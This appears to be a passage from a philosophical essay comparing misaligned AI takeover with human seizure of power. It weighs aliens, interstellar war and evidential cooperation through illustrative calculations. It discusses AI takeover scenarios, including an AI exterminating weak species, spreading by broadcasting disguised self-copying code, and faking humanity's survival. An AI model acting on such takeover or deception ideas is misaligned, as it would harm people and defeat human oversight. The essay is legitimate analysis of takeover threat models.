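
Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings for some other purpose, such as food. Many would rather leave land wild than build on it, even if the buildings could house enormous numbers of happy digital minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. The number of conscious minds would then depend on which machines did the work most cheaply, and those machines would be much the same under unaligned AI. He concludes that alignment is clearly good for people alive now, but that its value to a total utilitarian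 is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero.

Greenblatt replied that incidental consciousness in working machines matters little, since he expects only a tiny fraction of computation to go into ordinary production. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, after long reflection and with advice from much smarter minds. By one agent's standards, another agent that also aims at good experiences could get only a hundredth as much good from the same computer. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on views fairly like his own, but expects less agreement from AIs because current training might give them messy and very specific goals.

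Greenblatt's reply is persuasive if most value comes from deliberate effort, but it supports human control in general much better than it supports human rule. In one of his examples, people with 10% of the wealth want vast amounts of computation for altruistic purposes, while the rest compete for status by buying things like scarce land on Earth. The altruists could buy most of the computation cheaply, so most of space would go to good uses even though most people didn't care.

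A single ruler would not have to trade with anyone. If the ruler were drawn at random from the same population, the chance that space went to the altruistic use would be only 10%. A group of ten random people would have about a 65% chance of including at least one altruist who could bargain with the rest. People who seize power are not a random sample, so the real chances are probably lower. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the value of human rule from estimates that set the value of human control at 100%.

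### Whether humanity is a typical civilization

Riché takes a different approach to estimating what aliens would do. Under his similarity hypothesis, a civilization descended from humanity would produce, on average, about as much value per unit of space as other space-faring civilizations. He starts from the principle of mediocrity, which means treating humanity as a random draw from such civilizations until there is reason to think it unusual.

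Riché gives two reasons for staying close to that starting point. First, nobody knows how the traits of a civilization's founders would affect what it does billions of years later, so even a real difference between humans and aliens may not justify a different forecast. Second, the founders of space-faring civilizations may resemble one another more than aliens in general do, because they have all won a long series of contests between species, societies, companies and finally individuals trying to influence the first superintelligences. He speculatively guesses that other civilizations would create 95–99% as much value per unit of space as humanity's would, with an 80% range from a quarter as much to twice as much.

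Not knowing what aliens or our descendants will value is a reason to expect similar averages only if we have no reason to expect one to be higher. Humans may have such a reason. If there are no moral truths apart from what particular beings value, people will judge by human values, which humanity's descendants are more likely to share than aliens are. Riché lists this among the existing arguments against similarity, and it makes a best guess of 95–99% look too high.

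Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, called the hypothesis implausible in Tremlett's symposium. He argued that people can steer humanity's future towards the outcomes they judge best but have no such influence over aliens. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about how much value each civilization should be expected to produce, not how much anyone can change it. John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like leaving space to other civilizations. Riché thought it would not, because humanity and the aliens each have some chance of building AI with good values, whereas a misaligned AI is the result of having already failed to do so. He considers releasing one strongly negative.

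MacAskill was sympathetic to some version of the mediocrity principle, and would extend it to civilizations that AIs build. But he thought the full principle was hard to combine with the belief that people's actions matter. Suppose Earth's civilization is heading for a future worth V, and people could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. It would be arbitrary to say that the average alien civilization is worth exactly V rather than V+ or V−. He preferred to ask directly whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than those of a random civilization. Riché replied in the symposium that the problem is small as long as people can predictably change the future's value by less than about 1%, but that it could become large for somebody choosing the moral values of the first superintelligence.

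When comparing AI takeover with human rule, the mediocrity hypothesis no longer applies once it is clear who has seized power, because people then know a great deal that separates their civilization from a random one. The hypothesis can still supply a value for the aliens, since it assumes they are worth the same as humanity's average outcome, as judged before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity is equally likely to end up with an AI takeover worth 0.2, human rule worth 0.5, or a well-governed future worth 1. The average is about 0.57, so aliens would be much better than the AI and slightly better than the human ruler.

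### Putting the estimates together

A simple calculation combines these views with the replacement share. It is an illustration, since every input is a guess. Take the space that Earth's successors would settle as one unit, and let

- s be the replacement share,
- a be the value per unit of space under aliens,
- m be the value per unit under a misaligned AI, and
- h be the value per unit under human rulers.

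On this scale, empty space is worth 0 and space under human control in general is worth 1. Space is worth m if an AI takes over and expands, and h if human rulers expand. If nobody from Earth expands, aliens settle a fraction s of the space, which is then worth s × a in total, where a is the value of space under aliens. The calculation leaves out any value an AI might add through acausal trade.

AI takeover is worse than no expansion when

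m < s × a.

With s at two thirds and Greenblatt's range of 0.5–0.9 for a, the threshold is between 0.33 and 0.6. His whole range for m, 0.1–0.3, is below that. On those figures, the long-run future would be better if nobody from Earth ever settled space than if a misaligned AI did.

An AI takeover is therefore better than no expansion if m/a is greater than s. On Greenblatt's figures, m/a is between 0.11 (0.1/0.9) and 0.6 (0.3/0.5). If someone rejects the reasons for expecting many aliens and sets s at 0.15, m only has to exceed s × a, which is 0.075–0.135, and nearly all of Greenblatt's range for m is above that. If an AI would use space as well as aliens would, as Barnett's utilitarian argument might suggest, then m/a is 1 and an AI takeover is better whenever s is below 1. Soares's table implies that m is close to zero, so on his view leaving the space to aliens is better unless s is tiny.

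The value of a should also allow for aliens that lose control of their own AI. Soares wildly guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. In his scenario where humanity never builds superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over and a 30% chance that a misaligned alien-built AI does. Three eighths of the takeovers by outsiders would then be by misaligned AI. If evolved aliens are worth 0.7 and any misaligned AI 0.2, the average is

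5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51,

and the threshold at s = 2/3 drops from 0.47 to 0.34. That is still above Greenblatt's range for m. But if evolved aliens are worth only 0.5, the threshold is about 0.26, and an AI near the top of his range would be better than no expansion.

If both regimes expand, the gap between human rule and AI takeover is simply h − m. The values of s and a affect it only if one regime is more likely than the other to stay at home. If the human regime expands with probability e and the AI with probability f, the expected gap is

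e × h − f × m + (f − e) × s × a.

A human regime might well choose not to settle space. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who already exist with homeowners who block new housing near them (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard"). Both are small, powerful groups, and those who would gain from growth have little say. A society might limit its numbers in this way and be a utopia for its members while giving up much of the value it could have created. A single ruler would be an even smaller group. But if aliens would settle two thirds of the unused space at a value of 0.7, that space would still produce about 0.47. This is more than twice what it would produce if an AI took all of it and used it at a value of 0.2.

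The table compares four invented rulers who expand, with a = 0.7 and m = 0.2. "Neither" means that nobody from Earth expands, which leaves a value of 0.47 when s is two thirds and about 0.11 when s is 0.15.

| Ruler | h | h − m | Best to worst, s = 2/3 | Best to worst, s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broadly decent** | 0.8 | +0.6 | human, neither, AI | human, AI, neither |
| **Wasteful** | 0.3 | +0.1 | neither, human, AI | human, AI, neither |
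| **Very wasteful** | 0.05 | −0.15 | neither, AI, human | AI, neither, human |
| **Cruel** | −0.5 | −0.7 | neither, AI, human | AI, neither, human |

Changing s only moves "neither" up or down the order. Whether human rule is better than AI takeover depends on the ruler. A wasteful ruler who builds monuments across the galaxies does little better than the AI, and one who fills them with suffering is far worse than leaving them empty. As noted in Forethought's essay on the ranking, an AI is more likely than a human to do nothing of value, but even a small chance of a sadistic ruler can outweigh this advantage of human rule. If a ruler had a one in eight chance of being the cruel one in the table and was otherwise the wasteful one, the expected value of h would be 0.2, the same as the AI's.

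Cruel rulers might be less likely to expand. In a footnote about a future without superintelligence, Soares expects the most terrible societies to be the least interested in spreading to the stars, partly because suppressing debate also badly damages science. With s at two thirds, a cruel regime that stayed at home would leave most of space to somebody better. But a ruler with loyal AI scientists could suppress debate among people without losing the research, so this protection would probably be much weaker under human rule.

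## What an expanding AI or human regime would do to the aliens it meets

A regime expanding from Earth would affect the aliens it meets. This effect is the second channel of value, M, and it could make one outcome better than the other even if an AI and a human ruler would settle exactly the same galaxies. The effect depends largely on how strong the aliens are. Some planets will have life but no intelligence yet, and some civilizations will be too young to defend themselves. At the edge of its territory, the regime may also meet expansionist civilizations as advanced as itself.

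### Those who cannot defend themselves

A planet without intelligent life has nobody to trade or join forces with. A settler would gain its matter and its share of starlight, which is very little. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a settler could leave a similar planet its daylight and still use nearly everything else. The settler would give up more by sparing the planet if it wanted to dismantle the star for fuel, and far more if it left the planet's future inhabitants room to spread.

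A misaligned AI that didn't care about life would take even the last billionth. It might first study the planet, because knowing how intelligence evolves would help it predict the behavior of aliens it met later, but records and a few samples would probably be enough. A human ruler might protect living planets out of wonder or religious feeling, or might clear them for settlers. Either regime would usually prevent new civilizations from evolving in its territory, so this loss doesn't affect the ranking unless one regime sets more space aside.

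Young civilizations are nearly as helpless. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Beren, 2025) estimates that a civilization using the energy of a whole galaxy could focus about 10^35 watts on a small target in a neighbouring galaxy. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules, so the beam would need about a thousandth of a second. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) expects contact between such unequal sides to go however the stronger one wants. The paper treats humans as the weaker side, but the same reasoning applies when Earth's successors are the stronger one. It calls a civilization selfish if it values only its own members' interests, and universalist if it values the same things wherever they occur.

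Trade gives weak civilizations a little protection. Comparative advantage means that a strong party can gain by trading with a weaker one that is worse at everything, because each can specialise in what it is relatively best at. But this assumes that the strong party can't take the weaker one's property. If the natives of a star system can produce 1 unit a year, they can offer a newcomer at most 1 unit a year to leave them alone. A newcomer that could produce 100 units a year from the same matter would do better by taking it.

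Whether weak aliens survive depends mostly on whether the ruler cares about them. Soares thinks the future might go drastically better if humanity helped guide a young species' development, though he is very unsure. A human ruler might do that, or might force the species to work. An AI that cared only about its own project would have no reason to do either once its machines worked better than the aliens.

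### Whether borders between equals would hold

Aliens as powerful as the regime they meet are in a much better position. Soares expects aliens and humans with aligned AI to have reached the limits of technology by the time they meet. He doubts that either side could destroy a civilization spanning many galaxies without using vast resources, so he expects them to negotiate, whatever they value. People fight wars that predictably leave everyone worse off, but he thinks ambitious species will discover better ways to find bargains that benefit both sides, just as they discover other technologies.

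In the simplest case, attacking a neighbour pays only if

p × G > C + R,

where p is the chance of conquest, G is the value of whatever survives to be taken, C is the cost of the attack, and R is the expected loss from retaliation. The attacker need not care about the victim at all for this to deter it. A strong civilization is therefore about as safe from an indifferent AI as from a greedy human.

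Beren argues that p is low and C is high between equally advanced galaxies that have prepared for war. His example is a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars are easy to hit because their orbits are predictable, but habitats that change course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

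Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but at nine tenths of the speed of light they arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender only has to blind them or nudge them off course. Invasion ships must brake before they arrive, and their exhaust would make them conspicuous for thousands of years.

On this account, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxies. Beren expects lasting borders, with wars mainly where two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. The defender's advantage is only slight between neighbouring stars. Defence also requires a civilization that distrusts its neighbour to scatter its industry and computers, which makes them slower and less efficient even if the neighbour never attacks.

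Beren is not a physicist and warns that some details could be wrong. Undiscovered weapons are a bigger worry. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a civilization spread across a galaxy would almost inevitably set off a disaster that could destroy all of it, unless it had extremely effective government. One candidate is vacuum decay, in which space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this is possible. It would be useless for conquest because it would leave nothing to take and would eventually reach the attacker's territory, but a ruler who preferred ruin to defeat could use it for blackmail.

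An attacker also has to worry about witnesses. *MAD with Aliens* (2013) points out that if civilizations are so close together that victims have no time to build defences, many others are probably near enough to watch the attack. The risk of being seen could give even weak civilizations some protection.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, models the effect of such unseen third parties on the Dark Forest argument, the idea that a civilization should strike any other it detects at once. Take a neighbour that will attack at every later step. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, the neighbour's attacks succeed 99% of the time, and the agent's own strikes succeed 90% of the time. With two later steps, striking gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps and doing nothing gives 1.91, a difference of 0.72. Dam proves that striking is sure to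 remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the chance that some unseen party intervenes is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is that difference, a is the chance of surviving a quiet step, and n is the number of later steps. Here the limit is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445. With two hundred later steps it falls to 0.039.

Above the limit, striking might still be right, but to justify it the agent needs some view about what third parties would do. An argument for peace needs one too, so the result gives no general reason to trust strangers. The result also assumes that agents want to survive as long as possible, and an AI that wants resources might accept more risk. Still, it removes the simplest argument for a first strike, which considers only the two civilizations involved.

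### Trade, alliances and company

Peers with very different values may have a lot to trade. A reader of Soares's essay suggested that humans could build their computers from whatever tiny structures the aliens prized, while the aliens ran their calculations using joyful conscious minds. Each side would give up very little and would see value in the other's territory.

Such trade could give an AI takeover more value per unit of space than the earlier estimates suggest. If the AI's neighbours cared about conscious life, they could offer it something in return for running some happy minds or sparing a young species within its borders. But an indifferent AI would just as readily create suffering in exchange for something from a sadistic neighbour, a trade that a decent human ruler would refuse but a callous one might accept.

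Some peers could even join forces. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) raises the possibility that alignment failures on different planets nearly always produce AIs with the same goal. Those AIs would be natural allies and might prefer meeting another misaligned AI to meeting a human regime. If alignment failures instead produce AIs with several competing goals that each require many resources, existing civilizations may prefer that humans solve alignment. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely.

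Humans might also value meeting aliens for its own sake. Soares suspects that it would make the future better, even though humanity would control less space. He thinks minds that humans had not made would enrich people's lives, and that people may care a great deal about other species getting a fair share of the universe. But if humanity held three times as much territory as its neighbours, he would not give away a third of its stars to make the shares equal, because he expects most of the value in a shared universe to come from humans and from their contact with aliens.

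One commenter objected that a civilization in an empty universe could simulate evolution, choose the aliens it liked best, and give them as much space as it thought right. It would then have company without having to accept whatever neighbours evolution happened to produce. Another commenter replied by asking whether a tiger or a designer housecat is better.

The objection is a good one if the benefit of meeting aliens is company, since whoever controls more space has more options. It is weaker if the benefit is fairness, because wishing that existing aliens had never existed is not fair to them. Companions created by a ruler would also live at that ruler's mercy, whereas alien peers would stay independent under either regime. The value of the peers' own lives therefore makes little difference to the comparison between AI takeover and human rule. The pleasure of their company slightly favours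 human rule, if the ruler would enjoy it and let others enjoy it too.

### Spite, stubbornness and haste

Even well-defended peers can suffer if one side wants more than resources. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden suggests that people might make a misaligned AI less harmful to the aliens it meets by keeping it from being spiteful or having values that make it unwilling to compromise, and by preventing bad decisions early on.

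A spiteful ruler gains something from the victim's loss. If D is the value such a ruler places on the destruction itself, the condition for attacking becomes

p × (G + D) > C + R,

and a large enough D can justify a war that no greedy ruler would start. Beren thinks an attacker motivated by hatred could bombard another galaxy more or less indefinitely, at a small but significant cost in energy. As in the debate without aliens, spite counts more against human rulers than against an AI with strange goals. The exception might be an AI whose training rewarded it for beating rivals, if it came to value their defeat in itself.

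It is less clear which regime would find it harder to compromise. An AI that maximizes the amount of something should accept any bargain that gets it more, because there is nothing else it would refuse to trade. People often refuse to trade away a holy place, a doctrine or their honour, whatever they are offered. A despot with a cause might refuse to tolerate alien unbelievers even when war would leave the regime far worse off than peace would.

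Bostrom argues, on the other side, that most people would much rather be sure of having one galaxy than take a 1% chance of having a hundred, because their wants are fairly easy to satisfy. A misaligned AI may have goals that more galaxies would always advance. Suppose each regime holds 100 galaxies and can start a war with a 55% chance of doubling its territory and a 45% chance of losing everything. An AI that values every galaxy equally would attack, because it would gain 10 galaxies on average, while a person who was already content would not. But someone who had seized the whole world might not be content, especially if they wanted to rule more than anyone else.

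A commitment race, in which agents hurry to bind themselves first so that others must give way, could cause a war that neither side wants. For example, two regimes might claim a region worth 100. If neither commits in advance, they split it evenly. If only one commits to fight for 80, the other accepts 20. If both commit, they fight and each loses 50. A regime that sees a chance q that the other has already committed expects 80 − 130q from committing and 50 − 30q from waiting, so committing is better when q is below 0.3. If both regimes put q below 0.3, both will commit and they will go to war.

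Distance makes this more dangerous, because neither regime can see what the other has decided until light from the other arrives. An AI would probably understand the trap better than an unaided human, but a ruler with good AI advice could understand it too. The risk may be greatest soon after a takeover, when an AI is still immature, or when a new ruler is proud and has nobody willing to object.

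### Whether human rulers would be kinder

Many people would expect a human regime to treat weak aliens better than an AI would. Soares expects humanity's distant descendants not to be cruel, even to aliens that could not fight back. He extrapolates from history, in which people have come to care about a wider range of others as they gained power and knowledge.

But human ethics often values only human life and happiness, as Baum and colleagues note. *Too Damned Quiet* (2011) doubts that advanced species would respect weaker ones, because living things everywhere have presumably evolved to compete for resources and the last few thousand years on Earth are not encouraging. The paper is discussing aliens, but humans also evolved to compete for resources.

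Soares's extrapolation is also less convincing for one ruler than for a whole society. Slaves, conquered peoples and their sympathisers did much to widen people's moral concern by arguing, protesting and rebelling. A despot with a loyal machine army could ignore all of that. The ruler's sympathies at the time of the takeover might then determine how every alien species encountered over the next billion years was treated.

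A human ruler could also do worse than an indifferent AI. In an illustrative scoring, a weak species' destruction counts as 0, its protection as 1, and its permanent enslavement in misery as −3. An AI that always destroys such species scores 0. A human ruler who protects them half the time and enslaves them a tenth of the time scores 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. If the chance of enslavement were a fifth, the score would be −0.1. With these values, human rule is better for weak aliens only if protection is more than three times as likely as enslavement.

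A ruler of ordinary decency would probably protect the aliens they met, since protecting a few planets would take almost none of their resources. Someone ruthless enough to have taken over the world is much less certain to do so.

### Signals that outrun ships

A regime might harm aliens long before its ships arrived. It could broadcast a machine design or a program disguised as something useful. If the recipients built or ran it, they might create a copy of the sender's AI, which could then take over their planet.

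A signal would reach a civilization 100 million light years away 25 million years before ships travelling at 80% of the speed of light. It could also go further, because the maximum distance anything can travel in an expanding universe is proportional to its speed. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the speed, so the ships could reach only about half (0.8^3) of the volume that a signal could. For aliens in the other half, a broadcast could be the only physical threat from Earth.

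The trick would work only on civilizations advanced enough to receive the message and build what it described, but not advanced enough to see the danger. That stage might last only a few centuries, so the sender would have to keep broadcasting, perhaps for many millions of years, towards targets it had not located. Defence is also easy, since a cautious civilization could refuse to run unknown code. Beren expects defenders to have a large advantage in cyber attacks between mature AI civilizations.

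A misaligned AI might think the attempt worthwhile even if it was very unlikely to succeed, because each success would give it another planet to expand from. A human ruler could also send a program loyal to them, but might care less about doing so if they wanted to enjoy their power in person and had no interest in an outpost they would never hear from. This counts slightly against AI takeover, but the chance of success is probably too small for it to matter much.

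### A record of restraint

An AI that expected to meet powerful aliens could also have a selfish reason to spare humanity and other weak species, because it might want those aliens to regard it as a safe neighbour. If it had exterminated its creators and every young species it found, the aliens might refuse to trade with it or might unite against it. Bostrom argues more generally that the universe's most powerful civilizations may have norms among themselves, and that we could expect a superintelligence to follow them where doing so was prudent, even if it had no moral motives.

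The resources needed to spare humanity would be trivial. If the AI expected to settle 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each, giving up the Solar System would mean losing one star in 10 million billion. The AI would lose more by delaying. If waiting a year to avoid harming people shrank its eventual territory by a billionth, it would lose about 10 million star systems. The greatest drawback would probably be the risk that surviving humans built a rival AI, though a superintelligence might find ways to prevent that without killing anyone.

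The AI's neighbours would also need a way to know what it had done. Light from Earth will travel ahead of the AI's ships, and the AI can't stop it. According to Beren, an array of telescopes about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could pick out details a kilometre across in Andromeda. Doing the same from a billion light years away would take an array 400 times wider, roughly 0.6 light years across, which a civilization with a galaxy's resources could perhaps build. That civilization might see cities disappear, but it could not tell whether the people in them were happy. An AI might also find it easier to fake humanity's survival than to tolerate humans.

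The neighbours might not care about the newcomer's past. Some could be misaligned AIs that had killed their own makers. Others might inspect the newcomer's code, or insist on jointly building a trusted AI to enforce any agreement, and would then learn little from the newcomer's past that they could not learn directly. *What can we say about the cosmic host* criticises Bostrom's idea for relying on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs want, how rational and expansionist aliens are, and whether such different minds would think alike.

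The argument gives an AI some reason for restraint, but nobody should count on it. An AI might also satisfy the argument by keeping only a small, closely guarded human population with little to live for.

A human ruler would have the same reason to treat weak aliens well, and could get the same advice from AI. But prudence might change an AI's behaviour more. An AI that destroyed others only for their matter would stop as soon as a good reputation was worth more than the matter, but a ruler who enjoyed cruelty might decide that it was worth the risk.

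## Evidential cooperation with civilizations that can never be reached

Civilizations that nobody from Earth will ever meet can still affect the comparison through D, the value of what a ruler's choices imply for them. The argument that D might be large comes from Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. People who accept ECL today have a reason to give some weight to what distant agents want, which can change how bad they consider an AI takeover or human rule to be, whatever the ruler thinks of ECL.

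### From twenty letters to a large universe

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from one that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives oneself $5. The letter says that the organiser chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. If everyone answers C, each gets $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. But D pays a person $5 more than C, whatever the others do.

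An evidential decision theorist treats their own answer as evidence about the others' answers. If answering C raises the probability that each of the others answers C by r, it gains $38r on average and costs $5, so it is the better choice when r is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The players need to be less alike when there are more of them. With five million other players, r would only have to be above one in two million.

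On Earth this reasoning seldom matters, because people usually have much better evidence about what others will do. But a big enough universe contains an enormous number of agents whose decisions correlate with ours, even if, as Oesterheld supposes, 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us on this question. If there are a billion correlated agents, and our cooperating is evidence that each of them is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

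This is different from betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize. Oesterheld compares it to drawing from a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. Any one ball drawn probably won't be blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. The comparison fails if one's choice influences either everyone or, far more probably, no one. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, ECL would then be a long shot, but this all-or-nothing case is unlikely unless one is already very confident in causal decision theory.

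The agents must also want different things, or they would have nothing to exchange. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. They can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to them, or build a flourishing society that other agents across the universe would value at 100. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of interesting things and miserable creatures, and could relieve much of the misery with little loss to the art. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help is evidence that the other helps too, and both do far better than if each had served only their own values.

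Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can benefit only agents with universe-wide values, meaning agents who care about what happens everywhere, including in places they can never physically affect. A person who wants to eat more ice cream, for example, gains nothing from a kind stranger in another galaxy, because the stranger cannot send any.

In the simplest case, ECL makes other agents' values count as much as one's own. Suppose n agents always make the same choice. Each can create u units for its own values, or w units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them help others, any one agent has a k/n chance of being among the beneficiaries each time, so it receives

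n × (k/n) × w = k × w.

Helping others is therefore better whenever k × w is greater than u. The number of agents cancels out, and so does the number of selfish agents who never join in. The agents one helps don't need to be able to return the favour, because the benefit comes from whichever agents are in a position to help. This distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which each side makes its help conditional on the other's.

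### What the terms of cooperation would be

Real civilizations would differ in their resources, options and beliefs, and they could not discuss terms. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the problem as bargaining between agents who do not know one another's values or circumstances. It shows that they gain the most from cooperating only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

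Any difference in how civilizations weigh values can waste some of what they could produce. Suppose one civilization can produce 4 units for value A or 5 for value B. It weighs the two equally, so it produces 5 for B. Another can produce 4 for A or 7 for B. It counts A double, so it produces 4 for A. Together they produce 4 for A and 5 for B. If each had done the opposite, they would have produced 4 for A and 7 for B, which is at least as good by either standard.

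Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld discussed putting everyone's values on a common scale and adding them up, but Treutlein objects that some agents could end up worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies each party's gain over having no deal and picks the outcome with the largest product. Economists derive it from a few plausible conditions, so distant thinkers might settle on it independently. However, applying it requires knowing what each party would do without a deal, and Treutlein regards this as an open problem when nobody negotiates.

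His model also shows when cooperation is worthwhile. Call agents with the same values and circumstances a type. If the universe is large, what an agent does at home is a negligible part of what matters to it, and its type gains from a compromise when

(share of other types) × (what each of them gives to its values) > (share of its own type) × (what each of its own type gives up).

The shares are the agent's own estimates of how common each type is. If each agent of another type would provide 3 units and each agent of one's own type would give up 1, cooperation is worthwhile only when other types make up more than a quarter of the total. If everyone had the same values, no trade would be possible.

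The gains can shrink quickly as the other type becomes rarer, because an agent who thinks the other type is rare expects less help and is also willing to give less. Suppose there are two types in mirror-image positions, and the value of resources grows with their square root, so that four times the resources do only twice as much good. If each type thinks that half of all agents are of the other type, the best deal is for everyone to spend half their resources on the other type's values, which makes everyone 41% better off than without a deal. If each thinks the other type makes up a quarter of agents, they spend only a tenth on it and gain about 5%. If each thinks it makes up a tenth, they spend about 1% and gain 0.6%. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

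Treutlein models cooperation between agents whose choices are evidence about one another using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, under which each agent's choice is the best one given what it indicates about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Treutlein proves that any outcome that leaves some agents better off than ordinary self-interested play, and none worse off, also qualifies. ECL is therefore coherent, but the theory allows a great many different deals and does not single one out.

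A deal between everybody might also be unstable, because some agents could do better by cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein gives conditions under which at least one stable deal exists, but the Nash bargaining solution is not always stable. These difficulties make it risky today to work out a precise plan for helping distant civilizations. They matter less for broad aims that almost any civilization would welcome, such as having neighbours who keep their agreements.

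### Finnveden's formula

Finnveden estimates how much more someone who accepts ECL should care about civilizations with other values. He imagines a choice between benefiting our own values by x units and those of a randomly chosen distant civilization by 1 unit. The overlap between civilization i's values and ours is v(i), which ranges from 0, where a benefit to its values is worth nothing to us, to 1, where it is worth as much as a benefit to our own. The average of v(i) over all N civilizations is f. Without ECL, helping the random civilization is worth f, so we should help it if x is less than f.

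With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what other civilizations will do when they face a similar choice. Let c(i) be the probability that civilization i's choice follows ours, and assume that it is otherwise independent of ours. If we help our own values, each civilization becomes more likely by c(i) to help its own, which is worth x × v(i) to us. If we help a random civilization, each becomes more likely by c(i) to do the same, which is worth f to us. Writing Σ for a sum over all civilizations, the two options are worth

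- helping our own values: x × Σ c(i)v(i)
- helping a random civilization: f × Σ c(i).

What we do ourselves is just one term among a vast number, so Finnveden ignores it. Helping the random civilization is now better if x is less than f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i). ECL has therefore multiplied the worth of helping it by

Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i) = 1 + Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ c(i)v(i).

Finnveden then defines two averages. The first, a, is our average influence on other civilizations, weighted by the values they share with us. The second, b, is our average influence weighted by the values they do not share. (This a has nothing to do with the value of space under aliens, which had the same letter earlier.) In symbols,

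a = Σ c(i)v(i) / Σ v(i) and b = Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ (1 − v(i)).

Since Σ v(i) is N × f, and Σ (1 − v(i)) is N × (1 − f), the multiplier becomes

1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (b/a).

Suppose that two civilizations in ten share our values completely and the other eight share none of them, so f is 0.2. Suppose also that our choice shifts each of the two by 3 percentage points and each of the eight by 1 point. The shifts total 14 points, 6 of them among civilizations that share our values. The ratio 14/6 is about 2.3, which matches the formula's 1 + 4 × 1/3.

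For his own estimate of f, Finnveden gives a one-third chance that he would end up with fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would want the same thing. Otherwise his values would be complex products of human history, and he would value benefits to evolved aliens at 10% of benefits to his own values. The average is

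1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10% ≈ 18%.

Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and assumes it is one third. The multiplier is then 1 + (0.82/0.18) × 1/3, or about 2.5. He calls the inputs terrible and guesses that with much more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The multiplier depends heavily on both guesses:

| Average overlap f | b/a = 0 | b/a = 0.1 | b/a = 1/3 | b/a = 1 |
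|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| **18%** | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| **5%** | 1 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 20 |

The multiplier is largest for people who would otherwise care little about aliens. When b/a is 1, as in Oesterheld's simple case, a benefit to a random civilization always counts as much as a benefit to one's own values. This doubles the weight on aliens for someone who would otherwise care half as much about them as about their own values, and multiplies it by 20 for someone who would otherwise care a twentieth as much.

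Civilizations that care only about their own surroundings don't affect the calculation, because they have no reason to engage in ECL and their c(i) is zero. Finnveden also leaves out civilizations run by misaligned AIs. He thinks including them would at most double the result, because they are probably no more numerous than evolved civilizations and our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. He also assumes that other civilizations face a choice like ours, with a similar x, but calls this assumption a bit shaky.

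### How ECL changes the value of each outcome

In his companion essay on the implications of ECL, Finnveden considers whether ECL makes an AI takeover less bad. An AI that seized power would at least act on its own values, and misaligned AIs in distant places might approve. If human choices are evidence about what those distant AIs choose, then humans giving some weight to what the AIs want is evidence that the AIs give some weight to what humans want.

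He thinks this effect is minor. He would be surprised if ECL gave a random AI's values more than half the weight of one's own, so preventing an AI takeover should keep at least half the value it seemed to have before. The reduction is probably much smaller, because it requires that human choices be evidence about AI choices, that the AI that takes over have universe-wide values, and that it accept ECL. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, and the AI's values got half weight when all three held and none otherwise, the average weight would be 1/16, or about 6%.

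The same reasoning could also count in favour of human rule. ECL makes it somewhat less important which universe-wide values win a struggle for power, because each side probably has supporters on other planets who are losing a similar struggle. But a ruler who wants palaces and obedient subjects has local values, and satisfying them does nothing for agents elsewhere. ECL therefore slightly favours an AI with universe-wide goals over a self-absorbed dictator, but would make little difference to how that AI ranks against a dictator devoted to some universal cause.

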